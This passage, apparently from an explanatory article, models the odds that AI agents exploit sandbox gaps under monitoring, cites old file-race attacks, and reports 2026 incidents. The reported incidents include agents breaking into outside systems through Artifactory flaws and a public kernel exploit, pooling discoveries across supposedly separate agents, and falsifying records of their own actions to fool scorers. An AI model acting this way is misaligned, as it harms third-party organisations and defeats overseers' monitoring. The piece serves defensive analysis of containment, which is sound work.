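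If each attempt has a probability p of 0.001 of succeeding and nobody ever notices a failure, an agent with unlimited attempts eventually succeeds. If each failure has a probability d of 0.01 of being noticed and ending the run, the agent's chance of ever succeeding falls to 9.1 percent, and the run lasts about 91 attempts on average. If d is 0.1, the chance falls to 1.0 percent. When d is much larger than p, this chance is close to p/d, so doubling d lowers it about as much as halving p.

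Detecting failed attempts helps little when an attempt to use the gap usually succeeds. Even if every failure ended the run, the agent would still get its first attempt, so its overall chance of success is at least p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

Ending one run also helps less if another run starts with the same gap. At d = 0.01, ten independent runs have a 61 percent chance of at least one success. At d = 0.1, a hundred runs have a 63 percent chance. Monitoring is therefore much more effective if someone closes the gap everywhere after the first failure they notice.

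Whether anyone notices a failed escape attempt depends partly on what the failure looks like. In Marchand and colleagues' longer tests, models sometimes crashed their own sandbox, leaving it unresponsive in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs and in 15 of 32 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Marchand and colleagues argue that in a real deployment a crash would lead to detection and leave the agent unable to act. But these were mostly attempts to exploit the kernel or the container runtime. An agent that missed a startup window might only receive a "permission denied" error, which ordinary commands often produce.

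In the formula, d covers both noticing a failure and ending the run, and the first can happen without the second. The tests that Wijk and colleagues examined led to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 27 June, an alert had led responders to agents that were misusing a shared internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents continued until their activity brought the service down a week later, so d was effectively zero for that alert.

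### Success rates in older race experiments

The formulas need a value for p, but estimating it from how often a race goes wrong in normal use can be misleading. Experiments from the 2000s on TOCTOU file-system races in privileged Unix programs show this.

Wei and Pu (2005), in *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems*, measured a race in rpm, a program that installs software packages. On average, 85 in 100 attack attempts succeeded, although the window lasted only a few milliseconds and took up less than 5 percent of rpm's running time. One reason was that rpm let other programs use the processor during the window, which gave the attacking process time to act.

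A longer window did not always raise the success rate. In the text editor vi, the window grew with the size of the file being saved, but attempts succeeded 8 percent of the time for a 500-kilobyte file and 4 percent for a 2-megabyte file. Wei and Pu found a very low chance of success for another editor, gedit.

These results came from a computer with one processor, where the attacking process had to wait its turn to run. Wei (2006), in *File-based Race Condition Attacks on Multiprocessors Are Practical Threat*, repeated the vi and gedit attacks on multiprocessor machines. The success rate rose to almost 100 percent for vi, even with a one-byte file, and from almost zero to 83 percent for gedit. Nearly all laptops and servers now have several cores, so a low success rate on a single processor would give little reassurance today.

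One defence from the period, designed by Dean and Hu, used the same kind of arithmetic as the table above in the defender's favour. It made a program repeat its check several times, so that an attacker had to win 15 races in one attempt. Dean and Hu had measured at most a 12 percent chance of winning any one race, and far less on single-processor machines. They estimated the chance of winning all 15 at less than one in 10^15.

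*Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Borisov, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) describes an attack that defeated Dean and Hu's repeated-check defence in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and 100 on Solaris. If all 15 races were equally hard, winning all of them in 92 percent of trials would require winning each one more than 99 percent of the time. Dean and Hu had multiplied probabilities measured against a simple attacker. Borisov and colleagues changed the conditions in which the program ran, which made every race easier to win. Their attack still worked when the program repeated its check many more times than Dean and Hu recommended.

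Cai, Gui and Johnson (2009) later defeated another probabilistic defence against file races. They concluded that programmers should use provably secure methods instead, which for file access means removing the race altogether.

People designed all these attacks against programs with known flaws, and none involved a sandbox's startup window, so they do not provide a value of p for an AI agent. They show that a race that is rare in normal use, or even in a simple test, can succeed most of the time under a deliberate attack.

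If p were 0.003, a series of 1,000 independent attempts would have a 5 percent chance of producing no success. A tester who sees 1,000 failures can therefore reasonably conclude that p is below about 0.003 for that kind of attempt, but a better kind of attempt may have a much higher p.

### When attempts are not independent

Real attempts are rarely independent, which sometimes helps the defender because they all fail for the same reason. Suppose half of a company's machines have no usable gap and the other half have one with p = 0.002. The average is still 0.001, but if an agent makes 1,000 attempts on one machine chosen at random, its chance of success is 43 percent instead of 63 percent. More attempts can't raise it above 50 percent, because attempts on half the machines always fail.

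Marchand and colleagues saw a similar mixture in their tests. Across all the tasks, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) each run could use. They describe this as a property of many weaknesses taken together, so a single weakness may not follow the same curve. They also warn that a weakness may exist even if no run succeeds at a given token budget.

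An agent can use a failed attempt to choose a better one, so p may rise during a run. In the same tests, telling GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 which weakness was present greatly sped them up at small budgets, which suggests that finding the weakness took much of the effort. With larger budgets, the hint still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5.

Agents can also learn from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents the company meant to keep separate pooled their discoveries through the shared service. About 1,200 agents took part, according to Wijk and colleagues. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of completing their task, because the results would help the others.

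The other agents can continue the search after such a run is ended. They still have whatever the stopped agent shared, and they may learn from its failure. The calculation for ten or a hundred separate runs can therefore be too optimistic about the defender's chances, even if the monitor works equally well in each run.

Agents might also reduce d. In the OpenAI tests, they looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions to deceive the automated scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in some of the transcripts they evaluated. A monitor that relies on records an agent can alter may miss more failures as the run continues.

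### How often agents look for another route

This arithmetic assumes that the agent tries to use the gap, which many agents never do. In cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, every model tested at least occasionally took an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach its goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent.

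These rates are better read as a sign of how often a model will leave the intended route, because not all of those actions were attempts to escape a sandbox. Even if only 1 percent of runs included one attempt to exploit a gap, 100,000 runs would produce 1,000 attempts.

Whether an agent looks for gaps depends heavily on its task. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI also found that agents using more reasoning effort sometimes turned to riskier strategies. If tightening a sandbox makes a task impossible and the agent has no acceptable way to give up, it may spend the rest of the run looking for gaps.

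Instructions and training can make a model less likely to look for gaps. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave a model the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) from the commercial version of Codex. The model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell to less than 1 percent of its earlier level. When Anthropic simulated one of its own incidents, two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often than the original model, though still at concerning rates.

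A hundredfold reduction is valuable but does not justify leaving a gap open. A malicious file or web page can also give an agent instructions, and the sandbox then has to stop a command the agent would not otherwise have chosen.

### Sakkinen's argument about container creation

The Linux kernel developer Jarkko Sakkinen thinks that even the small window in container creation is "unforgivable" when the confined process is a language model. Sakkinen attributes the danger to the model's speed rather than its intelligence. An agent can try all the known techniques very quickly, so a window that a human attacker would probably miss becomes worth trying repeatedly.

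Sakkinen prefers to use Landlock to confine an agent to a limited set of file-system objects. In a second post, Sakkinen says that Claude Mythos and similar agents have made the window left by pivot_root, the call that switches a container to its own file tree, too great a risk. Sakkinen proposes a new kind of kernel namespace that begins with an empty root. A container would then presumably start with no files in view, rather than with the host's file tree, which it must switch away from.

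In the Sandlock paper's measurements, Docker takes about a quarter of a second to start a trivial command, so an agent allowed to start containers could do so 1,000 times in under five minutes. At that rate, even a very small p offers little protection.

But speed helps only if p is above zero. A program that runc starts in the normal way cannot act before pivot_root, so an agent inside the container gets no attempts, however often it repeats the startup.

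The argument is much stronger when the agent can influence the setup from outside, as an attacker had to do to exploit the runc flaws that Sarai documented. Developers often let a coding agent build and start containers, and that permission may be enough. Sakkinen's warning matters more for these developers than for someone who only runs an agent's commands inside an existing container.

OpenAI's incident also partly supports the claim about known techniques. On 19 July, agents noticed that the machine beneath their sandbox had a recently published kernel flaw. They found public attack code, adapted it and gained root access to the machine. The flaw was there for as long as the kernel remained unpatched, so the agents did not need to act within a short window. Landlock might not have helped, because the kernel that enforces its rules was vulnerable.

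Sakkinen's posts are brief and include no measurements. They give a good reason to remove a gap when a fix is available, but they do not show that agents are using such gaps now.

### What caused the incidents of 2026

In the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published on their 2026 incidents, neither company attributes an escape to a startup window.

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages from Artifactory, a service that had internet access. The agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used them to make it send requests on their behalf. This route stayed open throughout a run, so an agent could work on it for hours.

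In one of the flaws, Artifactory processed part of a package before verifying that this was safe. But it did so every time it handled that kind of request, so the agents did not have to win a race.

The part of the incident closest to a startup problem did not succeed. An agent replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with one it controlled. If OpenAI's systems had then created or restarted the target container, they could have run the agent's image automatically. The agent would then have chosen what ran inside the new container, even if all the container's rules had loaded on time. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload used the replacement.

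Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available, so loading the same configuration earlier would not have prevented the incidents.

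Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is not a success rate for escapes, because Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape the test environment. The models were looking for a target they had been told to attack, and for most of each run they treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

The incidents are better evidence of how long an opening can go unnoticed, which matters because an agent with months to work does not need to rely on a gap that lasts milliseconds. The earliest incident dates from April, and Anthropic found all three in late July, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the activity.

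The conclusion about startup windows covers only the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's three incidents. Other incidents in 2026 may have had different causes. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case in which a pre-release OpenAI model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

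Agents also find and use sandbox flaws when asked to. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), an agent escaped a virtual machine three times, first through recently disclosed bugs and finally through new ones. Marchand and colleagues found that leading models reliably escape containers with common configuration mistakes. But every task in their benchmark includes a known weakness, so it does not measure how often the same models would escape from a well-configured, fully patched container.

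The lack of a known startup-window incident is only weak evidence that such gaps are safe, because an agent that finds an open network route or an unpatched kernel has no reason to try something harder. As administrators close those easier routes, agents may have more reason to try the timing gaps.
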